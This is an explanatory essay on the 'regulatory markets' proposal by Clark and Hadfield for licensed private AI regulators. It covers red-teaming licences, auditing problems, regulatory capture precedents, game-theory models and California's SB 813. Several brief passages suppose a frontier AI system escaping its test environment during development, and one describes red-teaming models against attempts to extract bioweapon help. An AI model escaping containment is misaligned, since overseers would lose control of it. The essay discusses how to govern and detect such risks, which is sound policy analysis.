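# Clark and Hadfield's "Regulatory Markets" proposal for licensed private AI regulators

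## How would a regulatory market work?

In a regulatory market, government and licensed private firms share a job that one public agency usually does alone. Government decides what regulation must achieve, and the firms work out how to achieve it. Regulated companies must buy this service but can choose the provider. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wanted government's role to fix the democratic deficit (private bodies making value-laden choices about AI) and the private firms' role to fix the technical deficit (rules without technical detail). *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) set out the design, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) kept it almost unchanged.

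### From the outcome to the licence

Government first sets an outcome, either as a number or as a principle. For self-driving cars, it could cap the accident rate or require that the public stay confident in road safety. Some of these choices look technical but are political. Statisticians have many measures of bias in a hiring tool, and no tool can satisfy them all, so Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests that government could pick one measure and set the threshold.

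Private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, then apply for licences. Each must show that its methods achieve the outcome government has set, and government licenses several in each field. Government holds each licensed regulator to that outcome, and the regulator turns it into requirements that its clients must meet. Under older performance-based regulation, government sets the outcome for the company directly and lets the company decide how to achieve it.

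Every target, such as a company that builds or deploys AI, must sign a contract with a licensed regulator or face penalties, and may later switch to another regulator. The contract and a government authorisation together give the regulator the power to set requirements, monitor the target and collect fines. In Clark and Hadfield's original version, the regulator could also revoke a target's licence to operate. A target in good standing with its regulator is also in good standing with the government.

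A private regulator could do all this with written rules and inspections, but Clark and Hadfield hope it would also use regulatory technology, meaning tools that monitor or steer the regulated company directly. A regulator of self-driving cars might take a data feed from the vehicles and use machine learning to detect driving that raises the risk of a crash. It could then demand a risk assessment from the manufacturer or change the cars' algorithms itself. A regulator of banks might prescribe a technique for protecting customers' data, or it might let each bank propose one and then test it.

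Government audits the regulators. It could track crashes across the whole industry and work out how much of any excess traces back to one regulator's clients, or check random samples of bank transactions for laundered money. Hadfield and Clark think the job is manageable because government assesses each regulator's clients as a group, so an agency might watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. If a regulator's results fall short, government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

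That last threat has to be believable, and Hadfield argues that it is when several firms hold licences, because a disgraced regulator's clients can move to another. By contrast, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the only private body that regulates securities brokers in the United States under the Securities and Exchange Commission, so shutting it down would leave the industry without its front-line supervisor. The Commission also approves FINRA's rules, whereas in a regulatory market the government would leave the rules to the private regulators and judge the results.

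### Competing on cost

Under the proposal, targets compare regulators on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public. The proposal depends on this restriction, because many companies would otherwise shop for the weakest oversight on offer. Licensing should prevent this by holding regulators to the level of quality government has set, so that a regulator can win business only by reaching that level more cheaply or with less disruption. For instance, training a drone's image-recognition model to resist deliberate deception is expensive and can make the drone worse at its job. A regulator that found a cheaper way to get the same resistance would attract clients. *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (Hadfield, 2025) describes the same division, with regulators competing to be cost-effective and government setting the level of risk.

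A regulator can lower its costs by inventing a better test or by testing less, and the client sees the same lower price either way. Only the government can tell which happened, by auditing the regulator. The original paper also leaves room for competition on quality above the licensed minimum. Clark and Hadfield imagined that good publicity from government reports might bring safer regulators more clients, or that government might reward an advance with a period of exclusive access to part of the market. Both incentives depend on someone being able to measure that quality.

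Price competition is useful only if several safeguards hold. Regulators must be formally and informally independent of their clients, or they will attract clients by being lenient (the next section covers this danger, known as capture). No regulator should grow so large that government cannot do without it, so the proposal includes a cap on market shares. Clients must also be able to switch regulators easily, because a client who cannot leave puts no pressure on its regulator. Clark and Hadfield would therefore require a departing client's old regulator to give its test sets and results for that client to the new one.

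I would be wrong to treat that last rule as free of cost.

A regulator's test set may be the most valuable thing it has built. If every departing client takes a copy to a competitor, building a better one becomes less profitable, which undermines the market's main purpose of attracting investment in such tools.

Under self-regulation, a company writes its own procedures. When European law gave people a right to have certain search results removed, for example, Google set up its own panels to judge the requests, and by 2016 they were handling close to 600 a day. In a regulatory market, Google would have to follow procedures written by an outside regulator, which would answer to government for the results. This regulator would also do more than an ordinary auditor, which typically checks a client against someone else's standard and reports what it finds. A private regulator writes the standard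 itself, continues to monitor the company after reporting, and can penalize it.

### Red-teaming under licence

The most detailed example in the 2026 article is red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm. Hadfield and Clark chose it because a small red-teaming industry already exists. Developers of frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, once relied only on internal teams but now also hire outside groups such as the non-profit METR. The goal in the example is to reduce the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon.

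The government first announces when it expects to license red-teaming companies and the deadline by which every frontier developer, whether or not it publishes its models' weights, must have a paid contract with a licensee. It then appoints an expert group as the licensing agency. Nobody yet knows how to quantify this risk, so the group starts from the general principle that a licensee's work must warrant "high confidence" that a model will withstand state-of-the-art attempts to extract help that non-state groups do not already have.

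Almost every word of that principle needs interpreting, and Clark and Hadfield leave that to the experts. The experts give early guidance to firms that plan to apply, decide on the first batch of applications, and then re-examine the licensees' methods and performance, perhaps quite often at first. As they learn, they add further qualitative requirements or specific metrics, so a firm licensed in the first year might need better methods to keep its licence in the third. Clark and Hadfield expect the guaranteed demand to attract funding, with some non-profit testers raising much larger donations and others becoming start-ups.

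### One company, three countries

National regulators rarely agree on a common standard, but Hadfield and Clark think a regulatory market could still spare companies much of the burden this creates. In their hypothetical example, seven private regulators use three different methods to check whether facial-recognition systems treat demographic groups alike, and each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts.

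| Regulators | Method | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Audit of the training data | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| 4 to 6 | Statistical tests of the system's outputs | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| 7 | Panels of people, similar to juries | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that hires Regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan. It needs representative training data but doesn't have to deal with the output tests or the juries. A company that hires Regulator 4 can sell in all three countries. A company that prefers the juries can hire Regulator 7 to sell in Canada and the Emirates, and can also hire Regulator 6 if Japan is lucrative enough. Each country keeps its own demographic targets, so Regulator 4 may have to apply a different threshold in each, but the company doesn't have to satisfy three unrelated methods of regulation.

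The saving is real, but it depends on how many regulators the countries have all approved. A company that wants to enter all three markets with a single regulator can choose from only three of the seven, and a fourth country with different preferences could reduce that number further. Clark and Hadfield also foresee pressure on a country whose requirements differ from the others'. For example, the third company might lobby Japan to accept juries. Japan would remain legally free to refuse, which it would not be under a binding treaty.

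### Can government measure the outcome?

All of this assumes that the results will reveal a bad regulator, which depends heavily on how often the harm occurs. A calculation with made-up rates illustrates this.

Suppose that cars under a competent regulator crash once per million miles on average. Over 100 million miles they will have about 100 crashes, though chance will typically move the count by ten or so in either direction. If cars under a second regulator crash twice as often, they will have about 200 crashes over the same distance, a difference too large for any agency to attribute to chance.

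Now suppose that the harm is a disaster, expected once in 1,000 model-years, where a model-year is one AI model in use for one year. A regulator that oversees four models for five years covers 20 model-years. The probability of no disaster in that time is 0.999 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 98%. For a regulator with ten times the disaster rate, it is about 82%. Government should expect a clean record from both, so seeing one should shift its odds in favour of the better regulator by a factor of only 1.2. It would need roughly 3,000 model-years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than one in 1,000. Only a disaster would settle the matter sooner, and revoking the licence then would be too late to prevent it.

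The expert group is a partial answer because it does not have to wait for a catastrophe. It can look at how a licensee tests models and how often those tests find something, and failed tests are common enough to count. But the group is then judging the licensee's method, whereas Hadfield argues that government can supervise private regulators because it can evaluate performance without knowing the right technology for achieving it. That works for car crashes, but for a rare catastrophe the experts must know what a state-of-the-art attack looks like and whether a given test would catch it. Government's shortage of this kind of knowledge motivated the proposal. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still have to recruit technical staff.

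The tests are also immature. According to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, panellists at a February 2026 workshop observed that typical evaluations try a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge over hundreds of turns of conversation. They also observed that evaluators mostly look for harms they already know how to measure. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes a version of the scheme, so it has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. An expert group could push licensees towards longer and less predictable tests, but for some years at least it could not say with much precision how much less likely a disaster is when a system scores well.

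### Too few customers

A market for regulators needs customers, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. Clark and Hadfield wrote that with two or three companies in a field, it would be hard to sustain several regulators, each with more than one client and each at risk of losing some. Their remedies are competition law, limits on market share and rules that make switching easy. In their later article, they add that a global market would support more regulators than a national one.

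These remedies mostly divide the existing business more evenly among regulators without creating more of it, and in a very small market they can conflict with each other. Suppose that there are five developers, and that no regulator may serve more than 40% of them. Each regulator can then have at most two clients, so the market needs at least three regulators. If government revokes the licence of a regulator with two clients, the remaining two regulators can serve only four developers, leaving the fifth without a regulator. Government would have to waive the cap, license a new regulator quickly or hesitate to revoke the licence, and the caps were meant to prevent that hesitation. A global market would help less than it might, because the same few developers supply much of the world.

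A red-teaming firm could spread its costs by also serving the far more numerous companies that build products on top of frontier models, and the original paper expects regulators to seek wider licences over time. Non-profit regulators could rely on donations. For now, though, there are few providers. The workshop panellists quoted by Fathom said that demand for independent assurance was still too weak and that venture capitalists were hesitant. A legal duty to buy assurance would fix the weak demand and perhaps bring in investors, but somebody has to build the licensing system first. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, participants in an April 2024 workshop of 33 experts listed licensing systems, clearer government goals and stronger technical expertise among the things still missing. Hadfield was the institute's first director,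 and its assessment of the idea is otherwise favourable.

### Harm before release

The forum post *Regulatory markets of AI safety* favors the proposal over other certification schemes but objects that it concentrates on checks just before deployment. Relying on such checks assumes that developers can perfectly contain a system while they build and test it. If a dangerous system could escape or do damage during that time, inspecting the finished product would be too late, and regulators would also have to examine the development process.

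Clark and Hadfield do not directly say whether a private regulator would be involved before a model is ready for deployment. In the original paper's drone example, developers submit models for testing before deployment, but Clark and Hadfield also expected private regulators to offer help with training and verification "during development phases". In the red-teaming example, the developer must hire a regulator by a fixed date, whether or not it has a model ready for release, so a regulator could in principle be present from the start of training.

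Hadfield's later work goes further, arguing that many evaluations require access to the model and to the process that produced it. Someone who tests a chatbot from outside cannot verify which training or filtering steps produced its behaviour, or whether the company has changed the model since. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) contrasts AI models with cars and medicines, which regulators can judge by testing the finished product. Frontier developers train their models in considerable secrecy, and outsiders do not know what goes into them.

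However, she wants access in order to understand the product that reaches the public, while the forum writer is worried about harm that occurs before there is a product. A regulatory market could cover that case, since it allows government to set an outcome for the laboratory itself, such as a limit on how often a system under test escapes its test environment. Government would then have to require the contract with a private regulator before training begins, and give its own auditors a way to learn of escapes that a developer would prefer to keep quiet.

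## Would private regulators hold companies to the standard?

When companies choose and pay their own regulators, they have an incentive to pick lenient ones, and regulators have an incentive to be lenient to win their business. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public, already affects government agencies. Companies lobby them, officials and industry staff move in the same professional circles, and agencies depend on information that only the industry can supply. A regulatory market adds private regulators that also depend on the industry for revenue. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that these regulators may "collaborate with those companies to cheat on government goals".

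Clark and Hadfield rely mostly on licensing to keep private regulators from being too lenient. A lenient regulator might win clients, but it could lose its licence if government found out. Government would have only five or ten regulators to watch, and it could compare their data. Clark and Hadfield also expect regulators to expose each other's cheating, because an honest regulator loses clients to a dishonest one.

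That last check looks weak, because a regulator can see its clients leaving but can't see how its competitor tests them. The rule that passes a departing client's test results to its new regulator would provide some evidence, but a company with a lenient regulator has no reason to leave. A regulator may also find it easier to match a competitor's leniency than to prove it. Most of the checking therefore falls to government. Clark and Hadfield's original paper examined four cases in which governments had tried something similar.

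### Four precedents

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by the risk that the borrower won't repay. Investors originally paid for these grades. From the 1930s, American regulators wrote the grades into their rules, for example by barring banks from buying low-graded bonds, and in the 1970s the agencies began charging the bonds' issuers instead. Issuers were then buying something like a permit, because many banks and pension funds could not buy their bonds without the right grade. The agencies kept Enron's grade high until it went bankrupt in 2001, and in 2008 they suddenly cut whole classes of mortgage-backed securities from the top grade to junk.

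The Securities and Exchange Commission gave certain credit rating agencies official status in 1973 without setting up any supervision, and it shielded them from lawsuits over bad ratings. A 2006 law gave the Commission more power but barred it from regulating how agencies determine their ratings. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created an office to review every agency once a year. As of 2019, that office did not name the agencies it found breaking the rules and could not bring cases against them on its own.

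Clark and Hadfield conclude that government must supervise private regulators properly and avoid depending on any of them so heavily that it can't withdraw a licence. They also want government to protect competition, since two of the ten approved credit rating agencies still dominated the market in 2019. But they cite research on Standard & Poor's, which damaged its reputation through errors and then recovered by rating more generously than its competitors. Splitting the market among more agencies would give more of them a reason to do the same, unless someone checked the ratings.

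Boeing's case was closer to self-regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' own staff certify parts of their aircraft. Before 2004, the FAA appointed these staff and they reported to it directly, though the company paid them. Under the later system, a unit inside the company selects them and the company manages them. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after new flight-control software behaved in ways that Boeing had documented poorly and pilots had not trained for.

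Government inspectors had been reporting for years that oversight was weak. In 2012 they confirmed that FAA managers had overruled staff who wanted to remove a Boeing administrator of the scheme. In 2015 they found that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing certification work, had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to a felony, though a judge later rejected the deal.

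Clark and Hadfield suggest that an independent safety start-up, spun out of a manufacturer and overseen by the FAA, would have done better because its staff would not take orders from Boeing's managers. But there are few makers of large airliners, so losing Boeing's business might close such a firm, which could make it as anxious to please Boeing as an employee would be.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program is a more hopeful case. Makers of devices such as pacemakers hire a private auditor from an approved list, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the auditor's report. Officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. Between January 2017 and August 2018 the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 to 2,711, and by then 14 auditing bodies had full or probationary recognition. Clark and Hadfield argue that capture is harder here,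 because an auditor would have to win over five governments instead of one.

They also thought it too early to judge whether the audits worked. The growth in numbers doesn't show whether they do, because manufacturers would welcome a convenient scheme whether or not its auditors were strict. Governments set the standards, sometimes in great detail, so the programme does not test whether private bodies would write good requirements.

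England and Wales came closest to the full design. The Legal Services Act 2007 created a Legal Services Board to approve and supervise the bodies that regulate lawyers directly. The Board can seek to cancel a body's approval if that body is likely to fail the objectives Parliament set. Nine such bodies were regulating individual lawyers in 2019. New kinds of legal business took about a third of the market within three to six years, but the regulators changed their own methods little because they barely competed. Many had grown out of the old professional bodies and still regulated a particular title, so a solicitor who wanted a different regulator might have to retrain for another profession. Clark and Hadfield conclude that switching must be easy. But regulators have little reason to court clients who can't leave, so the English experience can't show how regulators would behave if switching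 were easy.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Polluting firms in the Indian state of Gujarat could switch third-party auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in which half of the firms could no longer choose their auditor.

Since 1996 the state had required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the pollution regulator. The system had several protections that a regulatory market would also have. The regulator certified auditors, re-examined them every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports. An audit team could serve at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row.

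Many of the reports were still false. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost around 40,000. The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

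The trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor, whom they paid 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks. In the second year the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

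Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform had not just attracted better auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Plants had reason to worry about an accurate report, since the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the trial.

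These results support the proposal's use of government checks but cast some doubt on letting companies choose their regulators. Clark and Hadfield want government to carry out audits like the back-checks, and checking only a fifth of the readings was enough in this setting. But the trial also stopped plants from choosing and paying their auditors, which the proposal would let companies do. Because the trial made these changes together, it doesn't show how much the back-checks would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues expected them to be weak without random assignment, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired still profits from a reputation for leniency. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

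A defender of the proposal could fairly answer that Gujarat's regulator barely read the audits, so its threat to decertify auditors was empty. Clark and Hadfield do insist that the threat be believable. But this also means that certification, client limits and a power of revocation achieve little unless the regulator enforces them.

Government could instead keep several licensed regulators but assign companies to them, sending more companies to the regulators whose work passes the checks. Regulators would still compete, but to satisfy the government instead of the companies. The drawback is that a company could no longer leave a regulator that was slow or overpriced, and government would have to control fees itself.

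### Bounties and vigilance

The accuracy bonus in Gujarat worked because engineers could repeat a measurement. With AI, government may learn only that a regulator caught an unsafe company, or that it missed one. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked which of these events should determine a regulator's pay. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy more successful peers and occasionally try something new.

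Their model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. In the main example, a high-quality regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a low-quality one has no chance. But the investment lowers the high-quality regulator's profit by 1 unit.

The companies see this choice before making their own. They are racing to market, and a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast but runs a 60% risk of disaster. If a regulator catches it, the company must slow to half the speed of a safe one. A company can be safe always, never, or only when it faces a high-quality regulator.

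Government cannot tell the two kinds of regulator apart in advance. Under a "bounty" incentive it pays a regulator 1.2 units for catching unsafe behaviour. Under a "vigilant" incentive it pays every regulator 1.2 units per company but takes the money back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. Putting these numbers into the model's formulas gives the following profits for a regulator:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
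|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why bounties fail. A high-quality regulator deters these companies from cutting corners, so it catches nobody and earns no bounties to cover its investment. Regulators learn to stop investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

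A larger bounty would not change that row, because there would still be no violators to catch. A bounty above about 1.67 units would change the middle row, where every company is unsafe but 1.2 units is too little to cover the cost of good tests. A large bounty might therefore help make an industry full of violators safer, but it could not pay for good tests once every company complied.

The vigilant incentive also rewards deterrence. In the bottom row, a high-quality regulator now earns 0.2 and a low-quality one earns nothing. The high-quality regulator earns more as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of quality, which is 1 here. If low-quality regulators also catch some violators, the payment must exceed that cost divided by one minus the square of their detection rate. If they caught half, for example, the payment would have to be above 1.33.

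Even then, some regulators remain low-quality. Once companies are safe out of habit, as in the top row, a regulator can stop investing and keep its full payment until the companies notice. A payment above about 2.8 would make good tests worthwhile even if no company were ever safe. But Bova and colleagues warn that very large payments cause overregulation, where regulators slow companies down when society would gain from letting them take the risk. In their example, a detection rate of about 60% strikes the best balance.

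Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that regulates companies directly and detects violations equally well. The government deterred more dangerous behaviour, but the market did better overall because it caused much less overregulation. They find that overregulation stops being an important concern when a disaster would mostly hurt outsiders, so the market's advantage matters less in those cases. For catastrophic risks, the argument for private regulators would depend on them detecting violations better than government does, and the comparison assumes they don't.

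The model also leaves out most of the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat. It matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose, and no company bribes or colludes with its regulator. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that rewards from companies could outweigh anything government offers. This is plausible in their example, where the prize for winning the race is worth 100 units in each period and the government's payment is worth 1.2, although they did not calibrate these units to real money. The vigilant incentive also works only if government discovers what regulators missed, which is hardest for rare disasters.

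A later version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), renamed bounties "adversarial incentives" and tested smaller markets. Cutting the number of auditors from 50 to about 10 made no difference, but cutting the number of AI companies to about 10 weakened the benefit of paying auditors. This is a problem for frontier AI, which has even fewer developers.

All three researchers later worked with a larger group to add users to the game in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024). They found that without special incentives, a regulator always earns more by cutting corners, however severely it could punish developers. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers produced some safe development as long as the AI was not too risky for users, so the case against bounties is weaker than the earlier model suggests.

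Their other remedy was to let users see each regulator's record and refuse AI systems overseen by a bad one. In the model, a regulator receives funding only when people use the AI. A regulator therefore profits from being careful, even if every developer is already safe, as long as the funding multiplied by the share of users whose trust depends on the record exceeds the cost of careful regulation. In a regulatory market, this could reverse the conflict of interest, because companies that chose a lenient regulator would lose customers. It would do less to protect bystanders, such as victims of a terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon, who may never have used the system that helped the attackers.

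Users would also need to know which regulators are good. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) extends the game to include commentators who can supply this kind of information.

### Will government do its part?

Hadfield and Clark call government's failure to invest in oversight a core risk of their proposal. Fees from clients would pay for the private regulators, which protects them from budget cuts, but the officials who check them would still need funding. Hadfield and Clark also worry that a country with a lead in AI, such as the United States, may not want to restrain its own companies, and they accept that a regulatory market cannot create the political will to do so. They add that a more complicated system may be less transparent and easier to exploit.

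After a serious accident, the opposite danger is that legislators under pressure to act start dictating the details that the proposal leaves to private regulators. That prospect would give companies less reason to cooperate with a regulator whose requirements might soon be void, and investors less reason to fund its tests. A government could make both mistakes, neglecting oversight while nothing goes wrong and then rushing to replace the private regulators' requirements with its own.

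Governments may also rely on each other to supervise regulators. Clark and Hadfield originally noted that a poorer country could benefit from a richer one's oversight of the same regulators, but that if many countries did this, governments as a whole might spend too little on supervision. Their later article presents the practice as an advantage for less wealthy countries. Relying on other governments also weakens their argument that a regulator would struggle to capture five or six governments at once, because if most of them trust one of the others to do the checking, the regulator has to capture only that one.

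## How far do third-party audit laws follow the proposal?

California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, adopts one piece of the regulatory market, state-approved private assessors. It leaves out the requirement that AI companies hire an assessor and the state-set level of safety that the assessor would enforce. Illinois, Congress and the White House have each taken up different pieces. Some of this activity has a documented link to Hadfield, but much of it only resembles her work with Clark. Outside audits are routine in finance and other industries, so legislators could easily have thought of them without reading about regulatory markets.

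### From Toronto to Fathom

The Toronto workshop of April 2024 was a direct attempt to turn the proposal into a plan. According to Hadfield, participants included officials, large technology companies, firms that test AI, non-profits and academics. Besides the missing licensing systems and expertise, the resulting report, published in 2025, identified a need for insurance and for government processes that respond faster. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the report recommended pilot projects to try the approach in real settings and refine the tools for licensing and evaluation.

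The institute also mentions a Canadian case that it regards as an independent use of the same ideas. The telecommunications company TELUS worked with Armilla AI, a Toronto start-up, on an outside evaluation of a customer-service chatbot in two languages, covering its performance, robustness, bias and fairness. This shows that companies will sometimes pay for such tests. But TELUS volunteered, and no government set the standard or licensed the tester, so the case resembles the proposal only loosely.

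Armilla also sells insurance against AI failures together with its risk assessments, and Hadfield calls it her "go-to example" of regulatory technology. In the same 2025 article, she suggested that governments could encourage companies to buy regulatory services by offering safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences. This is softer than the original proposal's requirement that companies buy these services, which Hadfield and Clark kept in their 2026 article.

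Hadfield is linked to SB 813 through Fathom, the bill's sponsor. She gave the keynote at Fathom's February 2026 workshop on independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that the bill would later authorise. She also wrote an essay with Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* presents IVOs as a form of regulatory market, with several competing for licences to verify each outcome. This is good evidence that her ideas shaped how Fathom explains IVOs, but not that she helped write the bill, which already had licensed private certifiers in March 2025, almost a year before the workshop.

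### Protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish technical standards for safety and security and audit its clients about once a year. A developer that met the standards would be protected from tort lawsuits, in which victims seek compensation, over harm caused by a customer's misuse of its model.

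The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, or from a system that escaped during testing. Ball also considered weakening or ending the protection above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million.

Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims can't sue just because the fraudster used a phone. He also fears that a single powerful agency would attract lobbying from every group that AI threatens, such as professions that want the law to require one of their members to check an AI's work. His commission would therefore license private bodies, investigate them and revoke their licences, but would lack broad power to make rules. Because Ball leaves most decisions about acceptable risk to the private bodies, his plan does more to fix the technical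 deficit than the democratic one.

A developer would join only if it expected the protection to be worth more than the cost of certification. Suppose meeting the standards costs $20 million a year. A developer that expects to lose $50 million a year to misuse lawsuits would join, while one that expects to lose $5 million would not, even if its models were more dangerous. A developer's expected legal losses can be lower than the harm its models are likely to cause, because some harms are hard to trace to a particular model and a catastrophe might cost more than the company could pay.

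Every licensed body would also offer the same legal protection, so developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient one, as bond issuers did with rating agencies. Ball's main safeguard is that if a body loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid a careless body. But the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence if careful developers would lose their protection along with careless ones.

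Ball has cited the Alternative Investment Market, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, as a working example. Competing private advisers check each company before it lists, monitor it afterwards and report breaches to the exchange. But a company can't list there without an adviser, so the example is better support for Clark and Hadfield's compulsory market than for a voluntary one.

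### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill initially offered a bargain like Ball's but with much broader protection. Under the March 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. The defence would cover companies that used a certified system as well as its developer, and it would not be limited to misuse by customers.

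The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, gives an example of the consequences. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can't sue the company or the developer. Staff add that companies would be better off not looking for problems, since knowing about them might make the harm look intentional.

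The committee's staff also warned that certifiers competing for clients might start a "race to the bottom". The Attorney General could not change a certifier's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify, so it hoped to get one of the licences the bill would create.

Business and consumer groups both opposed this version. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care". The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a developer could already tell a court that it had followed good safety standards, so the shield would matter most when a certifier's standards were bad, and injured people would bear the losses. This is a strong objection to the original defence, though it leaves out the value to a developer of knowing in advance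 what a court will accept.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would first assume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, and the injured person could present evidence to the contrary. The committee passed the bill 10 to 0. The January 2026 version created a state commission on AI standards, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). It also renamed the private bodies IVOs and removed the presumption, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

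By June 2026 the bill had moved closer to Clark and Hadfield's design in one respect. The commission would publish a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. Under the advanced standard, an IVO would judge whether a system's risk had stayed at a level appropriate to its purpose and potential harms. This test is vague, but it sets the kind of outcome that Clark and Hadfield call a principle.

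*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records the industry's objections to this version. TechNet, a trade association, warned that different states could define good practice in conflicting ways. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough to oversee standards for fields as different as health care and transport. Legislators then dropped the commission and both standards. The Senate gave final approval on 30 August by 37 votes to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

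### What California will do by 2028

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write the application requirements for IVOs, the criteria for approving them and the procedures for suspending or removing them by 1 January 2028. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature.

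The statute sets a January 2028 deadline only for the rules and procedures, so the agency could meet it without approving any IVOs. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, instead describes that date as the deadline for certifying IVOs.

An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests and metrics it proposes to use. The agency must consider the applicant's expertise, independence from the companies it assesses and handling of conflicts of interest. A company may pay its IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This bars a company from paying extra for a good report, but an IVO may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again, which was part of the problem with Gujarat's auditors.

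Each IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature every year on its methods and on changes to its funding, governance and application. The report does not have to include what the IVO found when it assessed AI systems, or how those systems performed afterwards. Under Clark and Hadfield's proposal, the government would judge regulators by their clients' results, and California's agency will need another source of information to do that.

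The grounds for removing an IVO also concern its conduct more than its results. They include misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity. In the March 2025 version, the Attorney General could revoke a certifier's status after a system it had certified caused significant harm. The signed law has no such provision, but incompetence is a listed ground, and the agency could perhaps treat an IVO's failure to catch a serious danger as a sign of it.

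No AI developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit under the scheme, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". All that remains of the liability shield is a sentence that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If the Consumer Attorneys were right that courts could already consider such evidence, the sentence gives developers little new reason to pay for an audit.

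A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may sell audits. It creates a state registry of AI auditors. Only registered auditors may offer or conduct an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Four designs compared

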